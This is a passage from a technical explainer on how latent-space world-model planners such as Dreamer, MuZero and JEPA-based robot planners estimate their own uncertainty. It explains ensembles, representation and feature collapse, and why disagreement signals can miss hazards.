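# Estimating uncertainty in latent-space world models used for planning

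## How agents plan in a learned latent space, and what they need to know about their own ignorance

A world model is a learned model of how an environment changes over time and how an agent's actions affect those changes. An agent can use one to compare courses of action by predicting their results instead of trying each one. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea from cognitive science, through an early control system with an added module that predicted its future inputs, to the work of Ha and Schmidhuber. In 2018, they showed that an agent could learn entirely inside simulations that a neural network produced.

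Predicting every pixel of a future camera image takes a lot of computation, and most of the pixels are irrelevant to the task. Many recent agents therefore compress each observation into a latent state, a vector or set of codes written $z$, and predict only how the latent state will change. This makes planning computationally practical. However, even in a situation unlike anything in its training data, a learned predictor outputs a next latent state of the same form as any other, with no indication that it may be unreliable. Before it moves, a robot that acts on such predictions needs an estimate of how far to trust each one.

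A latent-space planner has four parts. The encoder maps an observation to a latent state. It often needs a history of observations, since a single video frame does not show, for instance, how fast an object is moving. The latent predictor takes a latent state and an action and returns the next latent state. Feeding each output back in with another action produces an imagined rollout, a sequence of latent states predicted without new observations. The third part computes scores from the latent states so that the agent can compare futures. These scores may be rewards (the payoff at one step), values (the expected sum of later rewards) or a planning cost. A designer may add guardrail costs to the planning cost, which are meant to rule out unsafe plans whatever the task. The fourth part, search, tries out actions in imagined rollouts and keeps those with the best scores.

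### Three families of planner

Dreamer is a series of agents that learn their behaviour inside their own world model. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the third version, DreamerV3, which outperformed specialised methods on more than 150 tasks with a single set of hyperparameters. Its world model is a recurrent state-space model (RSSM), which keeps a deterministic memory $h_t$ beside the random codes $z_t$:

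$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t), \qquad \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t).$$

The middle expression is the encoder, which uses the current image $x_t$. The last is the latent predictor, which predicts the same codes from memory alone. *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024), in describing DreamerV3, calls the encoder's distribution over codes the posterior and the predictor's distribution the prior. Each new image produces a posterior that corrects the memory, but an imagined rollout has no images, so the model uses only the prior.

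DreamerV3's training loss has three terms. The first trains the model to reconstruct the image and to predict the reward and whether the episode continues. The second pulls the prior towards the posterior, so that the predictor learns to predict the encoder's output. The third, at a tenth of the weight, pulls the posterior towards the prior, which makes the codes easier to predict. The last two terms can cause the codes to lose information about the input, because uninformative codes are the easiest to predict. Hafner and colleagues therefore switch both terms off once the gap between prior and posterior is small.

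Dreamer searches during training. Its actor network chooses actions in imagined 16-step rollouts that start from the latent states of recorded experience. A critic network estimates the return beyond those 16 steps, and the actor learns to increase the predicted total. When acting in the environment, the agent samples from the actor without looking ahead, unlike its predecessor PlaNet, which searched at every decision. This is planning in a slightly loose sense, but the actor still optimises against the model's predictions, including their errors.

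The successor, Dreamer 4, combines a separately trained image tokenizer with a transformer that predicts the tokenizer's outputs (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). It learned to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft, a task of more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. It learned only from recorded play, so no real trial could correct the world model's mistakes while the policy was learning. DreamerV3 remains in use as a base for new methods, including the one in *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (2026) applies the actor-and-critic recipe to agents that take in both images and text.

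MuZero (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*) does not reconstruct observations. It uses three functions. A representation function $h$ encodes past observations into an initial hidden state, $s^0 = h(o_1, \dots, o_t)$. A dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and a hypothetical action and returns a reward and the next hidden state. A prediction function $f$ takes a hidden state and returns a policy (a probability for each possible next action) and a value. Before each move, the agent runs Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of hypothetical action sequences and mostly explores the branches that look promising. The search runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. The agent then picks actions in proportion to how often the search visited them.

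MuZero's loss compares predicted rewards, values and policies with their targets over five hypothetical steps. Nothing else constrains the hidden state, so it need not match the environment's true state or contain enough information to reconstruct the board. Such a model is "value-equivalent", the term that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses for a model that correctly predicts the quantities that matter for planning but may leave out everything else. The same book lists EfficientZero and the Gumbel, Sampled and Stochastic variants as descendants of MuZero. MuZero's original dynamics function is deterministic, so it returns a single next state rather than a distribution over next states.

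In a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, the model learns to predict the embedding of an observation, which is another name for its latent state. Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, define the planners in this family by what they lack. Their dynamics models learn only from prediction error in embedding space, with no reconstruction, reward or value. At planning time the user supplies a picture of the desired outcome, the encoder turns it into a goal embedding $z_g$, and the planner looks for the actions whose predicted embedding after $H$ steps lies nearest to it:

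$$a^*_{1:H} = \arg\min_{a_{1:H}} \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert.$$

JEPA researchers often call this planning cost an energy, and they usually minimise it with the cross-entropy method. The planner draws many action sequences from a Gaussian, rolls each one out, keeps the few with the lowest energy, refits the Gaussian to those and repeats. The robot then executes the first action or first few actions, observes again and replans.

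Models in this family differ mostly in where the encoder comes from. DINO-WM (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) puts a predictor on top of DINOv2, a pretrained image encoder whose weights stay fixed. V-JEPA 2-AC, introduced in *V-JEPA 2* (2025), does the same with a video encoder and needed less than 62 hours of robot-arm footage to train the predictor. Its latent state for one 256-by-256 image is an array of 16 × 16 × 1,408 numbers, more than the image itself contains. Any compression comes from what the encoder ignores, which the number of dimensions doesn't show. LeWorldModel (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) learns the encoder and predictor together from pixels, with only 15 million parameters. It needs a second loss term that spreads the embeddings out, because training on prediction error alone would lead to representation collapse, where the encoder gives every input the same latent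 state.

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) trained the largest JEPA predictor so far, with 8 billion parameters, on data from 12 types of robot. The encoder was again fixed and the predictor deterministic. *LaLa-World* (2026) plans towards goal images in the same way, using a world model that takes actions described in natural language.

| System | What training teaches it to predict | What scores a future | Where actions come from |
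|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Current image, reward, episode continuation, the encoder's next codes | Rewards and a critic's values | An actor that learned on imagined rollouts |
| Dreamer 4 | Masked image patches; the tokenizer's outputs; then actions and rewards | Rewards and values | A policy that learned on imagined rollouts |
| MuZero | Reward, value and search policy | Rewards and values | Tree search before each move |
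| DINO-WM, V-JEPA 2-AC, RoboJEPA | Next embedding from a fixed encoder | Distance to a goal embedding | Cross-entropy search, repeated as the robot moves |
| LeWorldModel | Next embedding from an encoder that learns alongside | Distance to a goal embedding | Cross-entropy search, repeated as the agent moves |

None of these training targets measures the model's own reliability, and looking at the predictions is a poor substitute. Terver and colleagues found a bug in the released V-JEPA 2-AC code, which compared two-step predictions with the embedding from one step too early. The models they retrained after fixing it planned much better, yet images decoded from the faulty model's rollouts looked very similar to those from the repaired models.

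### Two kinds of uncertainty

Average accuracy is easier to estimate. Zholus and colleagues report that the error of RoboJEPA's rollouts on held-out data falls smoothly as training compute grows, and that this error correlates strongly with success in planning. These results help engineers decide how large a model to train. But a planner evaluating a particular rollout needs an estimate of the error in that rollout and an indication of what kind of error to expect.

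*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht et al., 2026) gives the standard division of uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty, such as uncertainty about the next roll of a die, comes from randomness in the environment. For an agent that sees only part of its surroundings, it also includes the effect of hidden variables. More data of the same kind does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or imperfect learning, and more data can reduce it. A robot's uncertainty when it first encounters a wet floor is mostly epistemic.

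The common way to separate the two is to train several predictors from different random starting weights. The predictors give similar answers where data are plentiful, because they all have to fit the same examples. The spread between their answers, called ensemble disagreement, tends to grow where data are scarce, because few examples constrain the predictors.

The law of total variance makes the separation exact, at least within the ensemble. Let $x$ be one coordinate of the next latent state, for a given latent state and action. Pick an ensemble member $m$ at random and draw $x$ from that member's prediction, which has mean $\mu_m$ and variance $\sigma_m^2$. Then

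$$\operatorname{Var}(x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_m[\sigma_m^2]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_m(\mu_m)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

To prove this, note that the mean of $x^2$ for a fixed member is $\sigma_m^2 + \mu_m^2$. The variance of the mixture is the average of this quantity over members, minus the square of the average $\mu_m$. The average of the $\mu_m^2$ minus the square of the average $\mu_m$ is the variance of the means, so the total is the average of the $\sigma_m^2$ plus the variance of the means.

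Take two members that predict means of 0 and 2, each with variance 1. The overall mean is 1. The average of $x^2$ is 1 for the first member and 5 for the second, so 3 overall, and the total variance is 3 − 1 = 2. Of this, the average within-member variance contributes 1, the aleatoric part. The means each lie one unit from the overall mean, so their variance is also 1, the epistemic part. (The divisor here is 2, the number of members, because the two members make up the whole mixture. The formula for estimating a variance from a sample would divide by 1 and give 2, a sign of how rough a two-member estimate is.)

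Suppose instead that both members predicted a mean of 1 with variance 2. The total variance would again be 2, but all of it would be aleatoric. A planner given only the total could not distinguish the two cases, which call for different responses. In the first, the agent could gather more data or choose a plan that stays in more familiar states. In the second, both members predict the same spread of outcomes, so it makes sense to weigh those outcomes by their probabilities.

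The identity is exact, but whether its terms measure chance and ignorance depends on the models. If every ensemble member makes the same mistake, the epistemic term is zero even though the prediction is wrong. Berger and colleagues note that agreement indicates a good approximation only if the models have enough capacity to represent the dynamics. A single DreamerV3 model outputs a distribution over next codes, but the width of that distribution does not separate chance from ignorance. A single MuZero or RoboJEPA predictor outputs one point, with no width. If each point is treated as a distribution with no spread, an ensemble of such predictors supplies only the epistemic term.

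### Why planning finds the model's mistakes

Uncertainty matters especially in planning because a planner chooses actions by their predicted results, which favours actions whose results the model overrates. This is called model exploitation. Suppose a planner compares $N$ candidate plans, and its estimate of each plan's cost is the true cost plus an error that averages zero. A plan can have the lowest estimate because it is good or because its error happens to be low, so on average the lowest estimate is below the true cost of even the best plan. If all the plans are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest estimate is below the true cost by an average of about 1.5 standard deviations with 10 candidates, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000. In this case, comparing more candidates lowers the predicted cost of the chosen plan but not its real cost. Real errors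 also vary in size and tend to be largest where training data are thin, so the chosen plan is disproportionately likely to come from those regions. The cross-entropy method then concentrates its next round of samples there. Dreamer's actor develops the same problem more slowly, over the course of training.

Designers already limit the damage from prediction errors without measuring uncertainty. *V-JEPA 2* restricts every sampled action to a movement of about 13 centimetres because larger actions are relatively unlike the training data, or out-of-distribution (OOD). When Terver and colleagues reproduced the system, they found that clipping the actions improved planning. Maes and colleagues replan after a few steps because prediction errors accumulate over longer rollouts. Dreamer 4 penalizes its policy for diverging from a frozen copy that had learned to imitate the recorded play. These precautions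 are reasonable, but they apply equally in familiar and unfamiliar situations. A limit on movement, for example, is too strict for a long reach that the model predicts well and too loose for a short reach towards an object it has never encountered.

Plans can also fail when the predictions are accurate. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) replaced the learned world model with the real simulator, which predicts perfectly, and planning still failed when the target lay beyond the end of the imagined rollout. The distance to the goal embedding can also be misleading. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) points out that a low latent cost helps only if it reflects progress the agent can actually make. In both cases, an ensemble of predictors could agree and be correct while the robot made no progress toward its goal.

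### What the encoder leaves out

So far the argument would apply to any learned model, including one that works directly on a robot's joint angles and speeds. Latent planning adds a difficulty of its own. The members of a latent ensemble do not read the observation. They read $z$, and so does any other estimate of uncertainty that takes only the latent state and the action as input. If the encoder maps two observations $o$ and $o'$ to the same latent state, then for any such estimate $U$ and any action $a$,

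$$U(\operatorname{enc}(o), a) = U(\operatorname{enc}(o'), a).$$

More members or better calibration cannot break this equality, since the difference between the observations was gone before the estimate began.

How much the encoder keeps depends on the training targets in the table. DreamerV3 is trained to reconstruct its input, which encourages its encoder to retain visual detail, though only for images like those in its training data. MuZero is not trained to do this, so its encoder may discard anything that does not help predict rewards, values and policies. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that latent prediction alone does not explicitly encourage a JEPA encoder to keep what a robot needs for control. The paper adds training terms that tie the latent state to the robot's actions and physical state.

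If the encoder discards a variable that affects later latent states, those states look random given $z$, and an ensemble whose members model noise will count the effect as aleatoric uncertainty. If the variable made no difference anywhere in the training data, the ensemble's uncertainty estimates won't reflect it at all. For example, a robot arm might learn to stack plastic cups with an encoder that ignores material, because every cup in training was plastic. If someone then puts a glass on the table, the encoder gives it the latent state of a plastic cup. Every member of the ensemble was trained on that state thousands of times, so the members agree closely on what will happen when the arm drops the glass the last few centimetres, even though the glass may break.

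## Representation collapse and why it makes every uncertainty signal read zero

The encoder in the cup-stacking example gave glass and plastic the same latent state. Representation collapse is the extreme case, in which the encoder gives every observation the same latent state, and a planner using such a model would detect no uncertainty anywhere.

### A constant encoder

Let $c$ be the shared latent state, so that $\operatorname{enc}(o) = c$ for every observation $o$. Suppose each member $m$ of an ensemble learns to output $c$ whatever its input, so $f_m(z, a) = c$. The prediction loss on any recorded transition is then

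$$\lVert f_m(\operatorname{enc}(o_t), a_t) - \operatorname{enc}(o_{t+1}) \rVert^2 = \lVert c - c \rVert^2 = 0,$$

which no other model can beat. In an imagined rollout, the first predicted state is $c$, and feeding $c$ back in gives $c$ again. Every member therefore predicts $c$ at every step of every plan. The goal embedding $z_g$ is also $c$, so for all plans

$$\operatorname{Var}_m\big(\hat z^{(m)}_k\big) = 0, \qquad \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2 = 0.$$

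Each plan appears to reach the goal exactly, with no epistemic uncertainty. The cross-entropy method has no basis for choosing among them, so the plans it keeps are arbitrary.

Comparing predictions with what happens next doesn't reveal collapse either. Maes and colleagues define surprise as the gap between the predicted future and the observed one, and LeWorldModel's surprise rises sharply when an object teleports. If the encoder is constant, that gap is $\lVert c - c \rVert = 0$, even if someone covers the camera. Only an unfamiliar action could still produce a nonzero signal, because the predictor receives actions directly. Ensemble members that learned to output $c$ only for familiar actions might disagree about an unfamiliar one, but their disagreement would be the same in every situation.

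### Collapse onto a few dimensions

Complete collapse is easy to detect, because the variance of the embeddings over a batch is zero. In dimensional collapse the embeddings still vary, but in only a few directions. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of their covariance matrix, which are the variances along its principal directions, give a rough count of the directions in use, called the participation ratio:

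$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

If $k$ directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the participation ratio is $k$. A latent state with 192 coordinates and a participation ratio of 3 varies as if it had only about three independent coordinates.

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, tested encoders with fewer than eight outputs in a simulated world with eight variables. An encoder with $M$ outputs recovered about $M$ variables well and the others poorly, instead of keeping a blurred version of all eight. What determines which variables survive is an open question. If the distance to a nearby person is one of the lost variables, ensemble members can predict everything else accurately and agree with one another, however close the person is.

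### When the controllable objects disappear

A model can also lose the variables that matter for control while its embeddings vary as much as the designer intended. In *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found this with LeWorldModel on SLIM, a benchmark they built. In each scene, the agent controls a small disc among coloured zones and usually a few objects of about the disc's size. It must push one object into a zone or, in the easiest scenes, just move the disc there. LeWorldModel succeeded in 3 of 1,200 trials on SLIM, compared with 98% of trials on PushT, a standard task with one large T-shaped block. A scripted controller with access to the simulator's true state solved every scene in the three easier tiers and 28% in the hardest, so most of the tasks were feasible.

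The encoder had discarded both the disc and the objects. When Strohm and colleagues trained a small network to read the disc's position from the latent state, its error was 163 pixels in a 512-pixel frame, compared with about 165 for always guessing the average position. They attribute this to how little of the picture responds to actions. Random actions change 0.37% of the frame per prediction step on SLIM, compared with 0.64% on PushT, so an encoder that omits every moving body adds little to the prediction loss. LeWorldModel's second loss term requires the embeddings to vary but doesn't specify what should vary. Tripling that term's weight or cutting it to a third left the model with at most one success in 400 trials.

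To detect the problem without running the robot, Strohm and colleagues feed 32 random actions into the predictor from the same latent state and compute

$$\text{action sensitivity} = \frac{\text{variance of } \hat z_{t+1} \text{ across the actions}}{\text{mean squared distance from } z_t \text{ to } \hat z_{t+1}},$$

after averaging the numerator and denominator over many starting states. The collapsed model scored 0.00038. They did not train an ensemble, but the consequence for one is easy to work out. If no member's prediction depends on the action, then the disagreement between members doesn't either. It may be large or small, but it is the same for every plan, so it can't steer the planner away from a risky one.

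The repair makes the latent states carry information about actions. A small extra network $h$, called an inverse-dynamics head, has to work out which action led from one latent state to the next. It does this once with two encoded states and once with an encoded state and a predicted one:

$$\lVert h(z_t, z_{t+1}) - a_t \rVert^2 + \lVert h(z_t, \hat z_{t+1}) - a_t \rVert^2.$$

The first term trains the encoder and the second trains the predictor. The head itself plays no part in planning.

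| World model on SLIM | Success rate | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.003 | 3 |
| With the predictor term only | 0.010 | 1 |
| With the encoder term only | 0.298 | 3 |
| With both terms | 0.348 | 3 |
| With both terms, but shuffled actions | 0.002 | 3 |
| Fixed DINOv2 encoder | 0.048 | 1 |
| Fixed DINOv2 encoder with both terms | 0.163 | 1 |

Most of the gain came from the term that trains the encoder, and shuffling the actions removed it, so the extra network alone does not explain the improvement. After the repair, the error in reading the disc's position fell to 8.5 pixels and action sensitivity rose to about 0.6. Success still varied widely across scenes. The repaired model succeeded on 99% of the scenes that only require moving the disc, 24% of the medium scenes, 16% of the hard pushing scenes and none of the hardest. On the medium scenes, a policy that ignores the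 goal and moves in one well-chosen direction succeeds 20% of the time.

Strohm and colleagues also changed the physics. Doubling the objects' radius made no difference, because the disc still rarely hit them. With lighter objects and a bigger, faster disc, 1.65% of the frame changed per step and the unrepaired model's success rate rose from 0.005 to 0.530. This supports their explanation within SLIM, but it doesn't establish a threshold for other environments. The unrepaired model reached only 0.100 on a SLIM variant in which 1.10% of the frame changed, while PushT needs no repair at the usual planning horizon.

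The repair did not transfer to a larger encoder with 22 million parameters, four times as many as the original. Action sensitivity recovered to 0.525, but the success rate reached only 0.033. Strohm and colleagues trained both sizes for the same number of epochs, so the larger one may have needed longer. On a simulated robot arm that moves a cube, the repaired model succeeded in 3 of 50 trials and the unrepaired one in 4, which is too few to show an effect either way. Across 28 trained configurations, every model with an action sensitivity below about 0.05 failed to plan, so the probe can rule a model out. Success rates above that value ranged from 0.01 to 0.83, so passing the probe doesn't show that a model can plan well.

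### How training prevents collapse

The simplest defence is to keep a pretrained encoder's weights fixed, as DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC do. Prediction error then trains only the predictor, so the encoder cannot drift towards a constant. However, the latent state then contains only what the pretrained encoder extracts, and the DINOv2 rows in the table show that this can be too little. Fixing these weights also doesn't protect any encoder that trains together with the predictor, such as the small optional one for the robot's own joint and position readings in the planners that Terver and colleagues study.

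Another defence uses two copies of the encoder. The first, the student, encodes the input, and a predictor tries to match the embedding that the second copy, the teacher, gives to the target. Training treats the teacher's output as a constant, a device called stop-gradient, so the student can't reduce its error by dragging the target towards its prediction. After each update the teacher's weights $\bar\theta$ move slightly towards the student's weights $\theta$:

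$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \tau \bar\theta + (1 - \tau)\theta, \qquad \tau \text{ just below } 1.$$

The method works in practice for many image and video models, although two constant encoders would still match perfectly. Maes and colleagues note that theoretical understanding of it is limited because it does not, in general, minimise a well-defined objective.

VICReg (variance-invariance-covariance regularization) instead adds penalties that a collapsed encoder cannot avoid. Its variance term computes the standard deviation of each latent coordinate over a batch and adds $\max(0, 1 - \text{standard deviation})$ to the loss. This rules out a constant encoder but would allow 192 coordinates that are all copies of each other. The covariance term discourages such copies by pushing the covariance between different coordinates towards zero. PLDM, an earlier JEPA planner that also learns its encoder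 from pixels, builds on VICReg, and its full loss has seven terms, including an inverse-dynamics term. When Maes and colleagues tuned PLDM on PushT, the best setting they found gave the inverse-dynamics term zero weight, so tuning on PushT would not have revealed its importance on SLIM.

LeWorldModel uses SIGReg (sketched isotropic Gaussian regularization), which comes from LeJEPA, a method for training encoders that Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun introduced in 2025. SIGReg pushes the whole distribution of embeddings towards a standard Gaussian, with variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. Testing that directly in 192 dimensions is impractical, so SIGReg draws 1,024 random unit vectors $u$, projects the $N$ embeddings in a batch onto each, and tests whether the resulting numbers look like draws from a one-dimensional Gaussian. The test, due to Epps and Pulley, compares the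 average of $e^{it\,u \cdot z}$ over the batch with its value for a standard Gaussian, $e^{-t^2/2}$:

$$T(u) = \int w(t)\,\Big|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{it\,u\cdot z_n} - e^{-t^2/2}\Big|^2 dt,$$

where $w(t)$ is a weighting function. The penalty is the average of $T(u)$ over the random directions. The Cramér–Wold theorem justifies the method, because a distribution whose projections onto all directions are standard Gaussian must itself be a standard Gaussian. For a constant encoder, the batch average has size 1 at every $t$ while the Gaussian value falls towards zero, so the penalty is large. If the embeddings vary with variance 1 in only three of 192 dimensions, their projection onto a random direction has a variance of about 3/192, which SIGReg also penalises.

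LeWorldModel planned worse than PLDM and DINO-WM in the simplest environment that Maes and colleagues tried, where a dot moves between two rooms. They suggest a possible cause is that the model forces its latent states to follow a 192-dimensional Gaussian, which may not suit such a simple world. However, the dot's position was as easy to read from LeWorldModel's latent state as from PLDM's, so the problem may be in the predictor or the planner.

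Dreamer and MuZero are protected differently, because some of their training targets come from outside the latent space. A constant latent state can't reconstruct two different images, so collapse would keep Dreamer's reconstruction loss high. In MuZero, a constant initial state would give the same reward, value and policy predictions for every position, which can't fit targets that differ between positions. But if every recorded reward were zero, a constant state would fit MuZero's reward and value targets perfectly. Reconstruction can also neglect small objects, because they cover few pixels. When Strohm and colleagues added a patch decoder to LeWorldModel on SLIM, the disc's position remained unreadable. That is only indirect evidence about Dreamer, which has a different architecture and also predicts rewards.

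### Does VICReg preserve information?

Arnez and Gomez-Villa (2026), in *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy*, argue that VICReg's penalties don't guarantee what they are meant to achieve. They model the latent state $Z$ as the encoder's output plus a small fixed amount of noise. The information that $Z$ carries about the observation is then its entropy $h(Z)$, a measure of how widely its values spread, minus a constant. An encoder that preserves information must therefore keep $h(Z)$ high. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of $Z$ and $\sigma_k^2$ the variance of coordinate $k$, then

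$$h(Z) \;\le\; \tfrac12 \ln|\Sigma| + C \;\le\; \tfrac12 \sum_k \ln \sigma_k^2 + C,$$

where $C$ depends only on the number of dimensions. The first inequality holds because a Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given covariance. The second holds because correlations between coordinates reduce entropy. VICReg in effect raises the quantity on the right, and raising an upper bound need not raise $h(Z)$.

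Arnez and Gomez-Villa compare embeddings spread evenly over a cube with a Gaussian that has the same variances. VICReg gives both the same score, but the Gaussian has higher entropy, by about 0.18 nats per dimension or 34 nats over 192 dimensions. A more extreme case would be a two-dimensional encoder that sorts all observations into four equal groups and places them at $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. Each coordinate has variance 1 and their covariance is zero, so VICReg's penalties are zero, even though the encoder has erased every difference within a group. SIGReg would penalise this arrangement because the projection of these points onto either axis takes only the values 1 and −1.

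Arnez and Gomez-Villa's main theorem states that the gap between the entropy and its estimate disappears when SIGReg succeeds completely, with unlimited data and projections. The paper is purely theoretical and doesn't test its predictions, including that embeddings will have nearly equal variance in all directions under SIGReg but not under VICReg. They also acknowledge that VICReg may preserve information in a particular case, although it doesn't guarantee this. In practice, SIGReg's guarantee is weaker than the theorem suggests, because random projections of high-dimensional data often look nearly Gaussian even when the data are not. High entropy also doesn't guarantee useful content, as LeWorldModel lost the disc and the objects on SLIM while training with SIGReg.

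### When the latent state recovers the world's variables

Klindt and colleagues identify conditions under which Gaussian regularisation does preserve the right content. They assume that the world has $N$ independent variables $z$ with standard Gaussian distributions, which an unknown function turns into observations. (Here $z$ is the world's true state and $h(z)$ is the latent state that the encoder assigns to it.) From one observation to the next, the variables change by

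$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1 - \rho^2}\,\eta, \qquad 0 < \rho < 1,$$

where $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise. The encoder must make $h(z)$ exactly Gaussian, with $N$ dimensions, and bring $h(z)$ and $h(z')$ as close together as possible. The theorem states that the best encoders are exactly those with $h(z) = Qz$ for some rotation or reflection $Q$.

The proof compares how quickly different functions of $z$ change. Since the variance of $h(z)$ is fixed, minimising the distance between successive latent states means maximising their correlation. A linear function of $z$ has correlation $\rho$ from one observation to the next, while its quadratic part would have correlation $\rho^2$, its cubic part $\rho^3$ and so on. With $\rho = 0.9$ these are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73, so any nonlinear distortion reduces the correlation. The encoder must therefore be linear, and the Gaussian constraint then restricts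 it to a rotation or reflection.

These transformations preserve distances, so in this idealised case the distance to a goal embedding equals the distance to the goal in the world's underlying variables, and total ensemble disagreement is the same in both sets of coordinates. A single latent coordinate may still mix several variables, such as 0.6 times height plus 0.8 times speed, so a guardrail on height would need a separate readout. *DSReg* (2026) aims to remove this ambiguity and recover the individual variables.

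The assumptions are strong. Klindt and colleagues prove that, within the class of worlds they consider, the linear guarantee holds only if the variables are Gaussian. They tested encoders on images of a simulated two-joint arm. When they drew the joint angles from the Gaussian model, linear recovery reached an $R^2$ of 0.95 (1 would be perfect). When the angles came from the recorded behaviour of a trained policy, it never exceeded 0.5. Planners often learn from such recorded behaviour. The theorem also leaves out actions and requires the latent state to have as many dimensions as the world has variables.

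In simulations that met the assumptions, SIGReg and VICReg both achieved an $R^2$ above 0.999 with up to 2,048 variables, so these results do not show that SIGReg is better. VICReg did do worse when the variables had heavy tails, meaning frequent extreme values.

### Disagreement has no fixed unit

Even a model that has not collapsed reports disagreement in units of its own latent space, which training can change. Take any encoder and ensemble, and multiply the latent states by a positive number $s$:

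$$\operatorname{enc}'(o) = s\,\operatorname{enc}(o), \qquad f'_m(z, a) = s\,f_m(z/s, a).$$

Multiplying every latent vector by $s$, and adjusting the predictor to match, gives a new model that makes the same predictions in different units. Its prediction loss, squared distance to the goal and ensemble variance are all $s^2$ times the original values. With $s = 1/2$, an ensemble variance of 0.08 becomes 0.02. A planner that rejects plans with variance above 0.05 would reject the plan under the first model and accept it under the second, although the two models are equally likely to be wrong. Without a defence against collapse, training pushes $s$ down because a smaller $s$ lowers the loss, and as $s$ goes to zero the encoder approaches one that maps every input to the same vector.

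SIGReg fixes the overall scale of the latent space, while VICReg's variance term only sets a minimum. Neither makes raw disagreement comparable between models, because two encoders with the same total variance can use different shares of it to represent the same object. These shares can also change which plan looks more uncertain. Suppose the ensemble variance is 4 in the first coordinate for one plan and 5 in the second coordinate for another, and zero elsewhere. Doubling the scale of the first coordinate raises the 4 to 16, so the first plan now looks more uncertain than the second.

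Dividing the ensemble variance by the typical squared distance between successive latent states would cancel $s$, as it does in Strohm and colleagues' action-sensitivity ratio. This division would not correct for unequal shares of variance or restore a variable that the encoder has dropped, and for a constant encoder it gives zero divided by zero. To set a meaningful limit on disagreement, engineers have to compare each trained model's disagreement with its actual errors, measured outside the latent space in units such as centimetres.

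## How unfamiliar observations end up in familiar latent states

Comparing disagreement with real errors helps only if unfamiliar observations change the disagreement. It may not change, even when the model's encoder has not collapsed completely and the model plans well in its usual surroundings. In feature collapse, the encoder maps an unfamiliar input to the same latent state as a familiar one, so the two inputs can't be distinguished by any later calculation on that state.

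### A hazard that the encoder learned to ignore

A warehouse robot might learn its world model on a dry concrete floor with shadows, paint marks and old stains that don't affect how it moves. MuZero's training doesn't require its encoder to keep these details. A JEPA encoder may also drop them if they are hard to predict from frame to frame, because keeping them would increase the prediction loss. An encoder that ignores stains may also ignore a film of oil that looks like one.

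A robot that locks its wheels at speed $v$ slides for a distance $v^2/(2\mu g)$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $g$ is 9.8 m/s². At 2 m/s it slides 0.34 metres on dry concrete with $\mu = 0.6$, but 2.04 metres on oil with $\mu = 0.1$. Five predictors trained on the dry floor might imply stopping distances that average 0.34 metres, with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. The oily floor has the same latent state as the dry one, so each predictor gives the same answer for both. The standard deviation on oil is therefore still 1 centimetre, even though the average prediction is wrong by 1.7 metres.

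Adding predictors to the ensemble doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the variance of their predictions for a dry floor. If those predictions are normally distributed, the variance estimated from $M$ of them has a relative standard error of $\sqrt{2/(M-1)}$, which is 71% for 5 predictors, 20% for 50 and 6% for 500.

Measuring the distance to the nearest latent state in the training data fails in the same way. The two latent states need not be identical either. If an uncertainty estimate $U$ changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance in latent space, then

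$$|U(z, a) - U(z', a)| \le K \lVert z - z' \rVert,$$

so observations with nearly the same latent state get nearly the same uncertainty. Giving each ensemble member its own encoder avoids the strict equality, because one encoder may keep what another drops. However, all of them learn from the same data and objective, so they may well drop the same things.

The oil differs from the glass in the cup-stacking example. Material never varied in the cup data, so the encoder's response to glass is an incidental result of training. Stains did vary, and the robot's training favoured ignoring them. In the theorem of Klindt and colleagues, distinct states always get distinct latent states, but the theorem covers only the variables that vary in the training data.

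LeWorldModel shows a milder form of this loss. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, Maes and colleagues trained small networks to predict physical quantities from the latent state. The predictions had a correlation of 0.998 with the gripper's true position, but only 0.213 with its rotation about the vertical axis. With DINO-WM's fixed features, the correlation for rotation was 0.917, so the images do show how the gripper is turned. Any uncertainty estimate based on LeWorldModel's latent state would have little information for detecting that the gripper was at an unusual angle.

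### The two-sided distance condition

Much of the early work on feature collapse concerned image classifiers. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) studied networks that end in a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain as inputs get further from its training data. The Gaussian process measures distance between the network's features, so it gives a confident answer for an unfamiliar image if its features are close to those of the training images.

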